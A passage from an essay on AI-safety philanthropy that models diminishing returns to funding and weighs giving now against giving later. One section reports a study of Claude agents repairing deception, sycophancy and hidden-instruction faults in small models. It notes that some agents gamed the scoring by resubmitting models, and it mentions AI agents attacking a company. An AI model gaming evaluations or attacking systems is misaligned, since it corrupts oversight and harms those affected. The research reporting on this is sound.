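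Surveys provide very little evidence about η. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt collected Oxford researchers' guesses about how much total effort would grow, but not about how fast the value of extra effort would fall. No published survey seems to have asked grantmakers for η directly. One could simply ask how much good the last dollar would do if the field's budget doubled, compared with the last dollar now. An answer of 70% would mean an η of about 0.5, while 50% would mean 1 and 35% would mean 1.5. The answers would be opinions, but from people who read hundreds of applications a year.

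For now, an η between 0.5 and 1 seems the most reasonable guess for growth spread over several years. Wagner-Döbler's result for young fields points to the bottom of that range, Cotton-Barratt's theory points to the top, and Cook's guesses fall in between. A higher value is plausible for a single year in which funding triples, because organisations can't triple their staff that quickly. With an η between 0.5 and 1, the 3.3-fold rise in 2026 would leave the next dollar with about a third to just over half of its former value, if nothing else changed.

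## What keeps extra money valuable while spending grows

As spending grows, diminishing returns reduce the value of an extra dollar, but its value at any given level of spending can also change. In the formula for marginal value, that is a change in k. To offset the 3.3-fold growth in spending in 2026, k would have to rise 1.8-fold if η is 0.5, and 3.3-fold if η is 1.

The curve can rise because the problem matters more. If the danger doubles, a grant that removes a fixed fraction of it does twice as much good. The curve can also rise because there are more good projects to fund. If spending and the number of projects at each level of quality both triple, donors can fund three times as many projects without lowering their standards, and the next dollar does as much good as before, whatever η is.

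### A larger and nearer danger

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites a survey in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if an AI system matched top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests. Within months, leading models had some of those abilities. If the forecasters are right, work that removes a fixed share of this risk becomes five times as valuable. That would more than offset a tripling of the money spent on it.

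A bigger danger doesn't always make a grant more valuable, though. Suppose a grant removes a thousandth of a 5% risk, or 0.005 percentage points. If the risk doubles to 10%, removing the same fraction reduces it by 0.01 points. But if people raised their estimate to 10% because the best methods for controlling AI had failed, the grant might remove only a three-thousandth of the risk, or about 0.003 points.

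A danger that grows is also different from one that people had underestimated. If the risk was 10% all along, donations made in 2019 did more good than the donors thought. Finding this out strengthens the case for funding AI risk over other causes, but it doesn't make a dollar given today more valuable relative to one given in 2019.

As Cotton-Barratt argued, a nearer danger leaves less time for other people to help. The field has spent roughly $3 billion so far. If it spends another $2 billion a year, the total will reach $23 billion in ten years but $9 billion in three. With logarithmic returns, a dollar is worth about two and a half times as much if dangerous AI is three years away rather than ten, provided that someone can use it in time. A grant for a five-year PhD, for example, would lose most of its value in that case.

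### Real systems and political openings

Early researchers had to reason about dangerous AI systems without one to examine. In 2026, the chief scientist of Redwood Research helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a kind of project no donor could have funded ten years ago. Coefficient Giving says better AI has also drawn many more qualified people into the field and given safety researchers new tools, such as ones for proving mathematically that software does what it should.

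Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to act on the view that AI progress was raising the returns to technical safety work, and spent 2025 catching up. A funder has little reason to admit to such a mistake falsely, so this is fairly good evidence that the returns to technical research at a given level of spending have risen, though it doesn't show by how much.

Growing political interest in AI has also led to many new advocacy projects. A group with a workable bill ready when Congress wants one can achieve more in a month than in several quiet years. But these openings also attract other people's money. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, suggests directing very large gifts to American elections and expects about $20 billion of spending on the 2026 contests. An extra $100 million would increase that by only 0.5%, so a donor would have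 to find a particular race or law where money was much scarcer.

### Buying research from AI systems

Most research grants pay for people, who take months to hire and years to train. If AI systems could do the research, a donor could buy more of it as quickly as computing power became available. That would raise the curve. It would also flatten it, because expanding the research would depend much less on finding researchers.

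Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on a small scale. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small AI models, such as deception, flattering users and obeying instructions hidden in documents.

For each fault, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a way to train the small model, and described it in a short paper. If a monitor (also Claude) approved the code, the copy trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate evaluator scored the result on three to five public benchmarks and shared it with all five copies to build on. The rules banned training on benchmark data or imitating a stronger model. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability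 to follow instructions.

Each method was scored on the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect one. Scores ranged from 26% to 96% across the ten faults, according to Anthropic. For every fault, the best methods also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Claude's best method beat the best human one on all seven faults the humans tackled, and Claude took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. The contest favored Claude, because the humans couldn't test and improve the ideas they submitted, while Claude's result was the best of about 150 scored attempts.

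The agents were still much cheaper than human researchers, at about $4 an hour each compared with $150. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day. The $960 excludes the cost of the chips used for training and the work of building the benchmarks.

In another test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of Opus 4.8. Its corrections closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. This suggests the method can also work on larger models, though in this test Sonnet 5 could only create training data, and the test covered the same ten faults.

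Chen and colleagues chose faults that benchmarks can measure. They didn't check whether the corrections survive a lot of further training on other tasks. They expect some serious faults to appear only when an AI works for days, so experiments on those faults would be much slower. They also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score.

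Much of the research that matters most is harder to check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that nobody can safely test whether a very powerful AI would cause a disaster by giving it the chance, so researchers have to use indirect tests and judge how much those tests prove. If training rewards AI agents for research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people are worst at spotting. A thousand papers by copies of one model may also share a single error, which makes them much weaker evidence than a thousand independent papers. In the worst case, the money would buy a convincing but false assurance that a dangerous system was safe.

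Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper, now leads Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. Resolution plans to combine well-paid researchers with a lot of AI labour, and to put much of its effort into theory. It argues that theory offers more ways to check an answer than trying to raise benchmark scores. The plan is a sensible response to the problem, but it hasn't produced results yet.

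*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, by a member of the safety group Apollo Research, proposes increasing this kind of funding in stages. A team might get $5 million at first, then $14 million, then $108 million, of which $100 million would pay for computing. Each increase would depend on evidence that spending more improves some agreed measure of safety. The essay accepts that the measure may improve while safety doesn't, and says funders should then stop. In the example, they would have spent $19 million before deciding on the largest grant.

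AI labour probably can't absorb tens of billions of dollars yet. At $960 a run, $100 million would pay for about 100,000 runs like those in Anthropic's study, and people would still have to choose the problems and decide which results to trust. If people must do a tenth of the work themselves, AI can raise the output of a fixed staff at most tenfold, however much a donor spends. Companies will pay for a lot of this research anyway, as Anthropic did, so donors would do better to buy AI labour for questions companies neglect.

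### How much money the field can absorb

Absorptive capacity is how much money organisations and grantmakers can use well within a given time. A group that could sensibly double its staff over two years might waste much of the money if it had to do so in three months. Resolution's $160 million grant allows for this with a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs.

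The shortage of grantmakers may be a bigger problem. One Coefficient Giving grantmaker has estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser, who runs one of the funder's AI teams, wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without the new hire, that money would usually go unspent for another year. He thought dozens of useful organisations didn't exist yet. Creating one takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing a grant, because a grantmaker has to work out what is missing and then persuade a strong founder to build it.

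The blogger Scott Alexander was the commenter who named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. He pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers, sometimes including him, who study the options for a month or two and then give away millions. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and that if it doesn't, the Fund should stop.

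Muehlhauser replied that the Fund mostly chooses among the applications it receives, while his new staff would spend much of their time on strategy and on starting organisations. He also gave four reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. What another donor can achieve depends on which reason applies.

| Why the organisation still lacks money | What another donor's gift does |
|---|---|
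| It wants a wider range of funders | Pays for work that Coefficient Giving can't easily fund |
| The extra work would do good, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar | Pays for less valuable work |
| It found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and Coefficient Giving can't reassess every group every few months | Lets the work start sooner |
| It is waiting for Coefficient Giving to assess it | Lets the work start sooner, if Coefficient Giving would have said yes |

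Alexander and Muehlhauser could both be right. Established groups can use some more money immediately, while a lack of staff holds back new organisations.

The shortage makes an ordinary donation to a large fund less valuable, because the fund may have to spend the money it already has first. It also makes hiring or training grantmakers more valuable. But the $30 million overstates what a new hire achieves, since the fund would probably spend most of it later anyway. If a year's delay reduces a grant's value by a fifth, someone who gets $30 million out a year sooner does as much good as an extra $6 million in grants, which is still an excellent return on one salary. Coefficient Giving often hires fewer people in a round than it wanted, so paying to train future grantmakers may help more than funding another position.

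Some evidence suggests that the shortage of grantmakers had left good projects unfunded. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled its staff in about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. One of its grantmakers said the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If the team had already funded all the best projects at $40 million, the average should have fallen. But he was encouraging people to become grantmakers, which may have biased his assessment, and further growth may do less good per dollar once the backlog of good projects has been funded.

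Coefficient Giving has since found ways to move more money with the staff it has. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the lead investigator, and Resolution's grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. More than half of the grants over $20 million it has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Large grants save staff time, but they suit organisations that can already handle large sums. Coefficient Giving still says staff time is its main constraint.

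Donors can sometimes avoid the shortage by funding projects that experts have already approved. OpenAI's contribution to the British government's Alignment Project, for example, paid for more of the existing proposals without a new selection process.

They can also support other grantmakers. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, worries that one programme officer's judgement can decide whether a charity survives. He also doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year, though Coefficient Giving's AI programme is on course to nearly triple in 2026. Lewars runs a business advising donors and acknowledges the conflict of interest.

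More funders would find good projects that one funder misses, but they would also back more harmful ones. If each of five funders has an independent 10% chance of approving a harmful project, there is a 41% chance that at least one will approve it. Lewars thinks a small number of professional funders could limit this risk by comparing notes. That seems reasonable, but funders who always agree would offer little protection against mistakes they all make.

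### Work that new money may not reach

In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens (2025) considers policy and advocacy much more neglected than technical research. He wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI until someone can show that it is safe, so people who oppose a ban may value the groups he supports much less. But the law also contributes to the gap, because American private foundations such as Good Ventures can't pay for election campaigns and face tight limits on funding lobbying, while individuals have more freedom.

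The source of money also matters more in politics than in technical research. Coefficient Giving says conservative groups benefit from having recognisably conservative donors, and groups working on European policy benefit from having European ones. A grant from a Californian billionaire could make either kind of group less persuasive, while an interpretability researcher can usually do the same work with anyone's money.

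Some groups limit how much of their income comes from one funder. If a group accepts no more than half its budget from Good Ventures, a dollar from someone else lets Good Ventures add another. Coefficient Giving calls this an implicit match. Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its dollar elsewhere, so the match adds only the difference in value between the two uses. Suppose Good Ventures' marginal grant does 1 unit of good per dollar and the group does 3. The outside dollar does 3 units of good, and moving the Good Ventures dollar adds 2, for a total of 5. If the group does only 1.5 units per dollar, the total is 2.

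Critics of AI companies may stay short of money for a different reason. Transformer wrote that it was reasonable to suspect that PauseAI, Evitable and MIRI would receive little from sales of Anthropic shares, because donors may not want to fund attacks on the source of their wealth. The head of PauseAI US has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a funder rejected a group to protect a company or because it thinks the group is ineffective. A donor who doesn't own AI shares is well placed to fund these critics, but still needs a reason to think their work is good.

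### Can outside donors still do 2–5 times as much good?

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving published its 2–5 times estimate comparing outside donors' grants with Good Ventures' marginal ones. It was looking for donors at the time, and in the same post it invited people who give at least $250,000 a year to get in touch. The estimate deserves some weight because Coefficient Giving knows the field's grants unusually well, but the post doesn't show how it arrived at the numbers.

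It gives four reasons why outside money is valuable. Three of them could give outside donors an advantage: Good Ventures turns down some excellent projects, some groups need a range of funders, and independent donors can notice things Coefficient Giving has missed. The fourth, that the whole field is underfunded, can't explain the multiple because it makes Good Ventures' marginal grant more valuable too.

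Spending growth in 2026 has probably reduced the advantage. According to Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving's spending is rising 2.4-fold and other funders' spending is rising 5.4-fold, or about threefold excluding the four funders with the least firm plans. A rough test is to assume that each group's marginal dollar becomes less valuable as its own spending grows, and that nothing else changes.

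| Growth in other funders' spending | Multiple if η is 0.5 | Multiple if η is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0-fold, without the least firm plans | 1.8–4.5 | 1.6–4.1 |
| 5.4-fold, with all plans | 1.3–3.4 | 0.9–2.3 |

Much of the other funders' money goes to organisations that Good Ventures also supports, but this test treats all of it as going to projects that Good Ventures doesn't support. The advantage has therefore probably shrunk less for political advocacy and critics of AI companies. It may have disappeared for technical groups that already have several large funders. FAR.AI, for example, had more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 from Coefficient Giving and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

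A multiple of about 2 is still plausible for a donor who looks for work that the large funders can't or won't support. But the donor's grants could do less good than before even if the multiple hasn't changed, because Good Ventures' marginal grant has probably become less valuable too. If that marginal grant now does half as much good as it did in 2025, an outside grant three times as good also does half as much good as a grant with the same multiple did in 2025.

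## Whether to give now or later

If each extra dollar for AI risk does less good as time passes, a donor with savings has a reason to give quickly. Giving sooner than planned for this reason is called front-loading. The opposite approach, patient philanthropy, is to invest money now and give a larger sum later. The choice between them depends partly on what the money would fund, because delay makes some work less valuable and other work more valuable.

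### Work that gains from an early start

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. He called this nearsightedness and gave it as his reason to put off specific research.

Ord set four considerations against this:

- **Course setting:** A field that is heading in the wrong direction gains more from a correction the earlier it comes.
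- **Self-improvement:** Skills, influence and better management last, so there is more time to use them if people acquire them early.
- **Growth:** An hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of work later, until the people who are easiest to reach have joined.
- **Serial depth:** Some research has stages that have to follow one another, like the storeys of a skyscraper, and extra money at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this one, because examples from business suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

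He therefore favoured building the field first, but allowed some exceptions. Early research could show whether the risk was credible, earn the field academic respect, and give a new movement something concrete to offer recruits.

The balance has shifted since then. Researchers can now study AI systems that misbehave, so they are less likely to work on the wrong problem. Efforts to grow the field also have less time to produce results. A training course that puts someone into a job within a year is still a good early investment, but a donor who funds a new university department is betting that there is a decade or more left.

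### Preparing for AI that comes soon

Cotton-Barratt argued for preparing for early AI because fewer people will have had time to help with it, but his two models gave opposite results. In the first, today's work has no effect on how much other people do later, so preparing for early AI is better because less work will have been done by then. In the second, work attracts more work, so raising the total done so far by 1% keeps it 1% higher from then on. With logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whether the total is small or large, so preparing for late AI is better because late AI is more likely. A donor preparing for early AI should therefore mostly fund research, and one preparing for late AI should mostly fund the field's growth, as Ord also thought.

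Cotton-Barratt's inputs are now eleven years old, but the first model is easy to update. Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, which makes the early scenario a quarter as likely as the late one. Suppose the field has spent $3 billion so far and spends $2 billion a year from now on. It will have spent $13 billion after five years and $43 billion after twenty, or 3.3 times as much. Keeping the old guess that today's work is 1.5 times as relevant to early AI gives:

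0.25 × 1.5 × 3.3 ≈ 1.2

That ratio is nearly even, down from about 3 with the 2015 inputs. If yearly spending instead rises to $4.6 billion after the first five years, the total after twenty years is $82 billion, and work on the early scenario is worth about 2.4 times as much. The result depends more on expected growth in other people's giving than on when AI arrives.

Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people would neglect early scenarios out of embarrassment, because someone who prepares for an event with a 1% chance will look foolish 99 times out of 100. Ord thinks that the professionals already in the field have since overcome this and may even give early scenarios too much weight, but that governments and universities still do too little to prepare for early AI.

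### How fast a patient donor would spend

The usual case for giving later rests on investment returns. *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* bases it on the "rate of pure time preference" (RPTP), which is how much people prefer a benefit simply because it comes sooner. Suppose investments return 7% a year and the cost of buying a given amount of welfare rises by 5% a year. Investors who discount their own future welfare by 2% a year will accept that return, but a donor who cares equally about people in every year can do about 2% more good by waiting a year.

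This reasoning is about buying welfare, but the cost of reducing AI risk could rise much faster than 5%. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes that no simple model or empirical finding shows how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, worked out how quickly a donor should spend a fund when nobody else is paying for the same thing:

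share of the fund to spend each year = r − (r − δ)/η

Here r is the investment return after inflation and δ is the rate at which the donor discounts future benefits. Trammell uses a different letter for η, but it has the same meaning as before, applied to yearly spending. A donor can count the yearly chance that AI arrives and makes the remaining money useless as part of δ. With a 7% return, the formula gives these results:

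| | δ = 2% | δ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| η = 0.5 | No best rate: waiting always looks better | 13% a year |
| η = 1 | 2% a year | 10% a year |
| η = 1.5 | 3.7% a year | 9% a year |

With logarithmic returns, the share is δ, whatever the investment return. A higher return gives the donor more to spend later, but each later dollar then does less good, and the two effects cancel. Nobody should apply the formula mechanically, because in some cases there is no best rate. If money grows at 7% forever and its usefulness falls slowly enough, every delay looks like an improvement, and the donor never gives anything.

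The best time to give depends heavily on other donors. In Trammell's simplest case with two funders, the more patient one spends nothing until the less patient one has run out of money. Suppose returns are logarithmic, the impatient funder has $900 million and discounts at 10%, and the patient one has $100 million and discounts at 2%. The patient funder should wait about 31 years if the impatient one moves first, and 38 years if both must fix their plans at the start without seeing each other's. The wait is shorter in the first case because the impatient funder can spend faster, knowing that the patient one will fund the later years.

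Disagreement about when AI will arrive has much the same effect as a difference in patience. A donor who expects AI in the 2050s, and sees large funders spending as if it will come by 2030, may do best to save everything for the years those funders would leave unfunded. By the same logic, a small donor may do best to give everything now if other people's money will mostly arrive later, since the present is then the underfunded period.

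### Models with a date for AI in them

Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* adds the arrival of AGI to a spending model. In the model, all donors act together and decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research will be enough to make it safe. Everyone dies if they haven't funded enough research by the time it arrives, but if they have, they can use whatever money remains to do good afterward.

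| Median date of AGI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| Ten years away | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| 2050 | Up to 3% a year |
| A hundred years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Shorter timelines favor faster spending, but 5% a year is surprisingly slow given an even chance of AGI within the decade. One reason is that Dickens assumed money left over after AGI would still have value. In an earlier draft, Dickens treated it as worthless, and the best plan spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes all of it. The best spending rate therefore depends heavily on how useful a donor expects money to be after AGI. Money could be almost worthless if AI makes everything cheap, or very valuable if the owners of capital shape what happens next.

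In the model, money also becomes research instantly and at any scale, which removes one of the main disadvantages of waiting. When a reader asked about people instead of money, Dickens tried a version in which the field starts with 1% of the workforce it needs and recruitment grows that workforce by 20% a year. With AGI expected around 2050, the best plan was to do nothing but recruit and train until then, which is an extreme form of Ord's advice on growth.

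Cook and Corlouer built a much larger model, with about 40 inputs. A single funder holds all the money meant for AI risk and divides its spending between research and influence over AI developers. Unspent money earns a return. Research and influence build up and combine into a measure of how prepared the world is. The funder looks for the schedule that maximises:

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

In this formula, p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t, and Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then. The discount rate d, set at 2% a year, allows for other disasters that would make the work useless. The integral adds up the discounted chance of success over every possible arrival date.

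Cook and Corlouer modelled a funder that starts with $4 billion, which grows at 20% a year at first and eventually at 8.5%. They varied the median date of AGI and the difficulty of making it go well. The results are the average share of the fund to spend each year between 2022 and 2030. The write-up's numbers for the hard cases vary slightly from place to place, so the last row is especially rough.

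| | AGI around 2030 | AGI around 2040 | AGI around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

They concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. Funders were spending at most 3% at the time. A hard problem calls for the fastest spending if AGI is near, because saving is then pointless, and the slowest if AGI is decades away. In the second case, a funder has time to let the money grow until it is large enough to reach the steep middle part of the success curve.

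The loss from choosing the wrong rate varies just as much. Compared with spending 4% a year forever, the best schedule raised the score by 39% in the medium case with AGI around 2030, but by less than 2% in the hard case with AGI around 2050. A donor with long timelines therefore has less reason to worry about the exact rate.

Cook later ran the model with most inputs drawn at random from the ranges he found plausible. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year, and the best plan with one change of rate was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He called these results preliminary. The rates are much lower than in the medium case with AGI around 2030 because they average over many worlds in which AGI comes late.

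### What has changed since 2022

More than half of the wealth behind the $4 billion figure belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, who lost it within a month of publication. Cook and Corlouer had estimated that effective altruists had $32.3 billion, including his $17 billion, and that about 15% of the total would go to AI risk. Without his money, the same method gives about $2.3 billion.

The "at most 3%" is also out of date, but the right replacement is hard to determine because it depends on whose money is counted. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI work in 2026. That is about 8% of Moskovitz's fortune, if his fortune is still around $12 billion, and a far higher share of whatever part he intends for AI. But in the middle case, people and institutions made rich by AI companies eventually give about $62 billion to AI risk. Adding Moskovitz's fortune brings the pool to over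 $70 billion, and the $1.85 billion expected in 2026 is about 2.5% of that.

A single funder controlling that whole pool would probably spend much faster, but no such funder exists, and the owners can't yet sell most of the shares. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that their model poorly captures the sudden arrival of rich new donors because it has money growing smoothly. After preliminary tests, they doubted that adding new donors would change the results much. But those tests predate this wave, so they are weak evidence about gifts on the scale now possible.

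Forecasts of AGI have also moved closer. In October 2022, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 2040, which Cook and Corlouer used for their middle column. Ord's *Broad Timelines* cites a chart in which the site's average forecast fell, within five years, from about 50 years away to about five years away. Taken alone, this change would move a donor from the middle column to the first, and from 12% a year to 30% in the medium case.

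Ord thinks donors should plan for a wide range of dates. His median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. In the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he still considered transformative AI likely to be a decade away. On his view, a project that takes five years to produce results would keep about 80% of its value, since there is only a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time after accounting for timelines.

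In the top reply to the forum version of *Broad Timelines*, the commenter accepts much of this but still favours work aimed at short timelines. He gives about a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. He also thinks early scenarios are riskier, and easier to plan for because less will have changed. He thinks work aimed at early AI is usually still useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at late AI is less useful if AI comes early.

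If the chance is spread evenly, Ord's 1 in 5 implies about a 4% chance each year that AI arrives, given that it hasn't already, and the commenter's 50% implies about 13%. These aren't forecasts of exactly the same event, but they show how much timelines alone matter. With logarithmic returns and no other reason to discount, Trammell's formula gives a spending rate of 4% of a fund each year on the first view and 13% on the second. Neither rate is close to spending the whole fund this year, and the case for doing that depends on what other donors are about to give.

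### Kaufman's case for front-loading

When Kaufman wrote *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* in December 2025, the median prediction market forecast was that Anthropic would go public in June 2027, and people were talking about a valuation of $300 billion. The company listed seven months earlier, at five times that valuation. His forecast that new money was coming looks more likely to be right now than when he made it, although donors have not yet given most of that money.

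In his example, other people give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000. If returns to each year's budget are logarithmic, his money adds:

- All now: ln(1.2/1) = 0.182
- Split evenly: ln(1.1/1) + ln(10.1/10) = 0.095 + 0.010 = 0.105
- All next year: ln(10.2/10) = 0.020

Giving everything now does 1.7 times as much good as splitting the money and nine times as much as waiting. Almost all the good done by splitting it comes from the half he gives now. If he invested the other $100,000, it would have to grow to about $909,000 in a year to do as much good as it would today. With an η of 0.5, giving everything now is still 1.5 times as good as splitting it, and the other $100,000 would have to grow to almost $300,000.

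The result depends on treating each year's budget separately. If progress depends on the charity's total spending over the two years, the total is $11.2 million whatever he does, and the timing makes no difference. As with the field as a whole, treating budgets separately fits recurring work better than research with lasting results. The tenfold rise was also chosen for simplicity. If funding instead grows 2.5-fold, as in the middle case for all AI risk philanthropy, a small gift now does 2.5 times as much good as the same gift later under logarithmic returns, or 1.6 times as much with an η of 0.5.

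Early funding can benefit even research with lasting value if the money helps an organisation grow. Coefficient Giving says that organisations need time to expand, hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years.

Suppose Kaufman's charity can at most double its budget each year without wasting money. If it has $1.1 million this year, it can use only $2.2 million next year, however much donors offer. If it has $1.2 million, it can use $2.4 million. The extra $100,000 lets it use another $200,000 next year and $400,000 the year after, all of it from other donors. A gift next year would add nothing, because the charity would already have more money than it could use. Not all the later spending should be credited to the early gift, since the other donors could have funded something else, but the gift may do far more good than the logarithmic calculation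 suggests.

Early funding achieves the most when it pays for something like an operations manager or a second research lead, and usually less when it pays for one more paper.

### Why large funders might already have fixed this

A large funder that expects its grants to do less good in 2029 than in 2026 can spend more now and less in 2029. It should keep moving money until the last dollar does equal good in every year. If large funders have done this well, small donors gain nothing by hurrying. An extra $100,000 from them today would lead the large funder to hold back $100,000 for later, and the charity would end up with the same budget in both years. So anyone who expects each donated dollar to keep doing less good over time has to believe that large funders have made a mistake or that something prevents them from moving the money.

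Surprise could explain past falls in the value of funding, since nobody planning a budget in 2022 knew that Anthropic would be worth $1.5 trillion four years later. It is a weaker explanation for future falls, because funders now expect much more money to arrive, and Coefficient Giving is already spending faster in response.

Funders who have cash today can bring forward only their own giving. A charity can't borrow against a gift that an Anthropic founder may make in 2028, and a pledge that the founder can postpone for decades is poor security for a loan.

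If a large funder gives earlier, the advantage of giving early shrinks by an amount that depends on how much funding is expected later. Suppose donors give $1.85 billion to AI risk in 2026 and $4.6 billion in 2028, including $1 billion each year from Coefficient Giving. If Coefficient Giving moved its entire 2028 budget into 2026, the totals would be $2.85 billion and $3.6 billion. With logarithmic returns, a dollar in 2026 would then do about 1.3 times as much good as a dollar in 2028, down from 2.5 times, so one funder could remove most of the advantage of giving early.

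Coefficient Giving would struggle to spend an extra $1 billion well, because its grantmakers are already short of time. It could have hired more of them sooner, so the shortage is partly its own mistake. A small donor who already knows a good organisation doesn't have this problem and can give this month.

The objection is also much weaker for organisations that large funders don't support, because nobody is adjusting those organisations' budgets from year to year. But a donor to such a group has a reason to give early only if newcomers are likely to fund it later. A campaign against AI companies may never receive money from people who own shares in them, in which case its funding might be as scarce in 2029 as it is now.

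### When waiting wins

Whether to wait comes down to a comparison of growth rates. Waiting does more good if:

R × s × q > g^η

R is the factor by which the invested money grows, and s is the chance that there will still be time to use it. The third term, q, is the change in how much good a dollar does at a given level of spending, for instance because people have learned what works. On the other side, g is the growth in spending on the same kind of work.

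For a two-year wait with a 7% return, R × s is about 1.05 on Ord's timelines, so waiting is slightly better than giving now if nothing else changes. On the commenter's timelines, R × s is 0.87, so giving now is better. If other people's spending grows 2.5-fold, waiting would break even on Ord's timelines with a q of about 1.5 if η is 0.5, or about 2.4 if η is 1.

Spending might not grow at all. AI shares could crash, or the new donors could prefer other causes. Ord also warns that if years pass without transformative AI, those who worried about it may lose credibility. Funding could then collapse while the danger remained, as happened in nuclear security, and a donor who had saved some money would be one of the few still able to help. This is the best reason for donors with long timelines to keep a reserve.

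Fast-growing investments can also justify waiting, but less often than they seem to. An Anthropic employee who expects the shares to triple might plan to hold them and give three times as much later. But if the shares do triple, the founders and thousands of colleagues will also have three times as much to give. If spending on AI risk triples as a result and returns are logarithmic, each dollar will do a third as much good, so the employee will have gained nothing by waiting. The employee would also lose much of the gift if the shares fell, possibly just when charities most needed it.

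A donor may learn a lot by waiting. Someone who would choose almost at random this December, but could find a grant twice as good after six months of reading, should probably read first. AI systems might also make some research several times cheaper in two years. That possibility is a reason to delay funding the research AI could do, and to start funding now the people who will have to check it.

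Cook and Corlouer found that saving could be better than giving now even with AGI expected around 2030, but only under unusual assumptions. In their example, the chance of success is 0.1% if AGI arrives immediately, the discount rate is 0.5%, and research can largely replace influence. The funder has almost nothing to gain in scenarios where AGI arrives early, so they save for those where it arrives late and more money might make a real difference.

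A donor might also keep money ready for a clear warning that AGI is about to arrive. Cook and Corlouer found that being able to spend 10% of the fund during a six-month warning improved the score by 36%. But including the warning in their model also raised the best rate of spending before it, perhaps because earlier research makes last-minute work more productive in the model. They guessed that doubling the emergency budget would produce only about 4% more research and 7% more influence.

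## When AI risk is a better use of money than other causes

A donor who expects AI risk spending to grow can give sooner, or can give to something else. Whether to switch at some later date depends on how far AI risk still leads the best alternative:

later lead = A × m × g^(−η) ÷ d

A is AI risk's lead today, meaning the good the next dollar does there divided by the good it would do in the best alternative. m is the factor by which AI risk's other merits change, and it would be 2 if the danger doubled and grants still removed the same share of it. g is the growth in AI risk spending, and η is how quickly that growth lowers the value of a dollar. d is the fraction of its present value that a dollar for the alternative keeps. The donor should switch to the alternative when AI risk's later lead drops below 1.

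Suppose a dollar spent on AI risk does 10 times as much good today as a dollar spent on the alternative. Spending on the alternative then doubles, and nothing else changes except spending on AI risk. If η is 1 for both causes, a dollar spent on the alternative does half as much good as before, so the two are equal once a dollar spent on AI risk does a twentieth as much good as it does today. That takes a 20-fold rise in AI risk spending. If η is 0.5 for both, a dollar spent on the alternative does 71% as much good as before, and AI risk spending has to grow 200-fold.

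Donors expect to give $1.85 billion to AI risk in 2026. A 20-fold rise would bring that to $37 billion a year, and a 200-fold rise to $370 billion, more than half of what Americans give to all charities. Even in the high case for donations from AI wealth, AI risk spending would reach only about $16 billion a year. With an η of 1, a dollar spent on AI risk would then still do 2.3 times as much good as a dollar spent on the alternative.

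A smaller lead disappears much sooner. If AI risk is twice as good as the alternative today and spending on the alternative stays flat, then with logarithmic returns the two become equally good once AI risk spending doubles, which it would in the middle case. Most disagreements about whether to move money out of AI risk are therefore disagreements about A.

### Where AI risk's lead comes from

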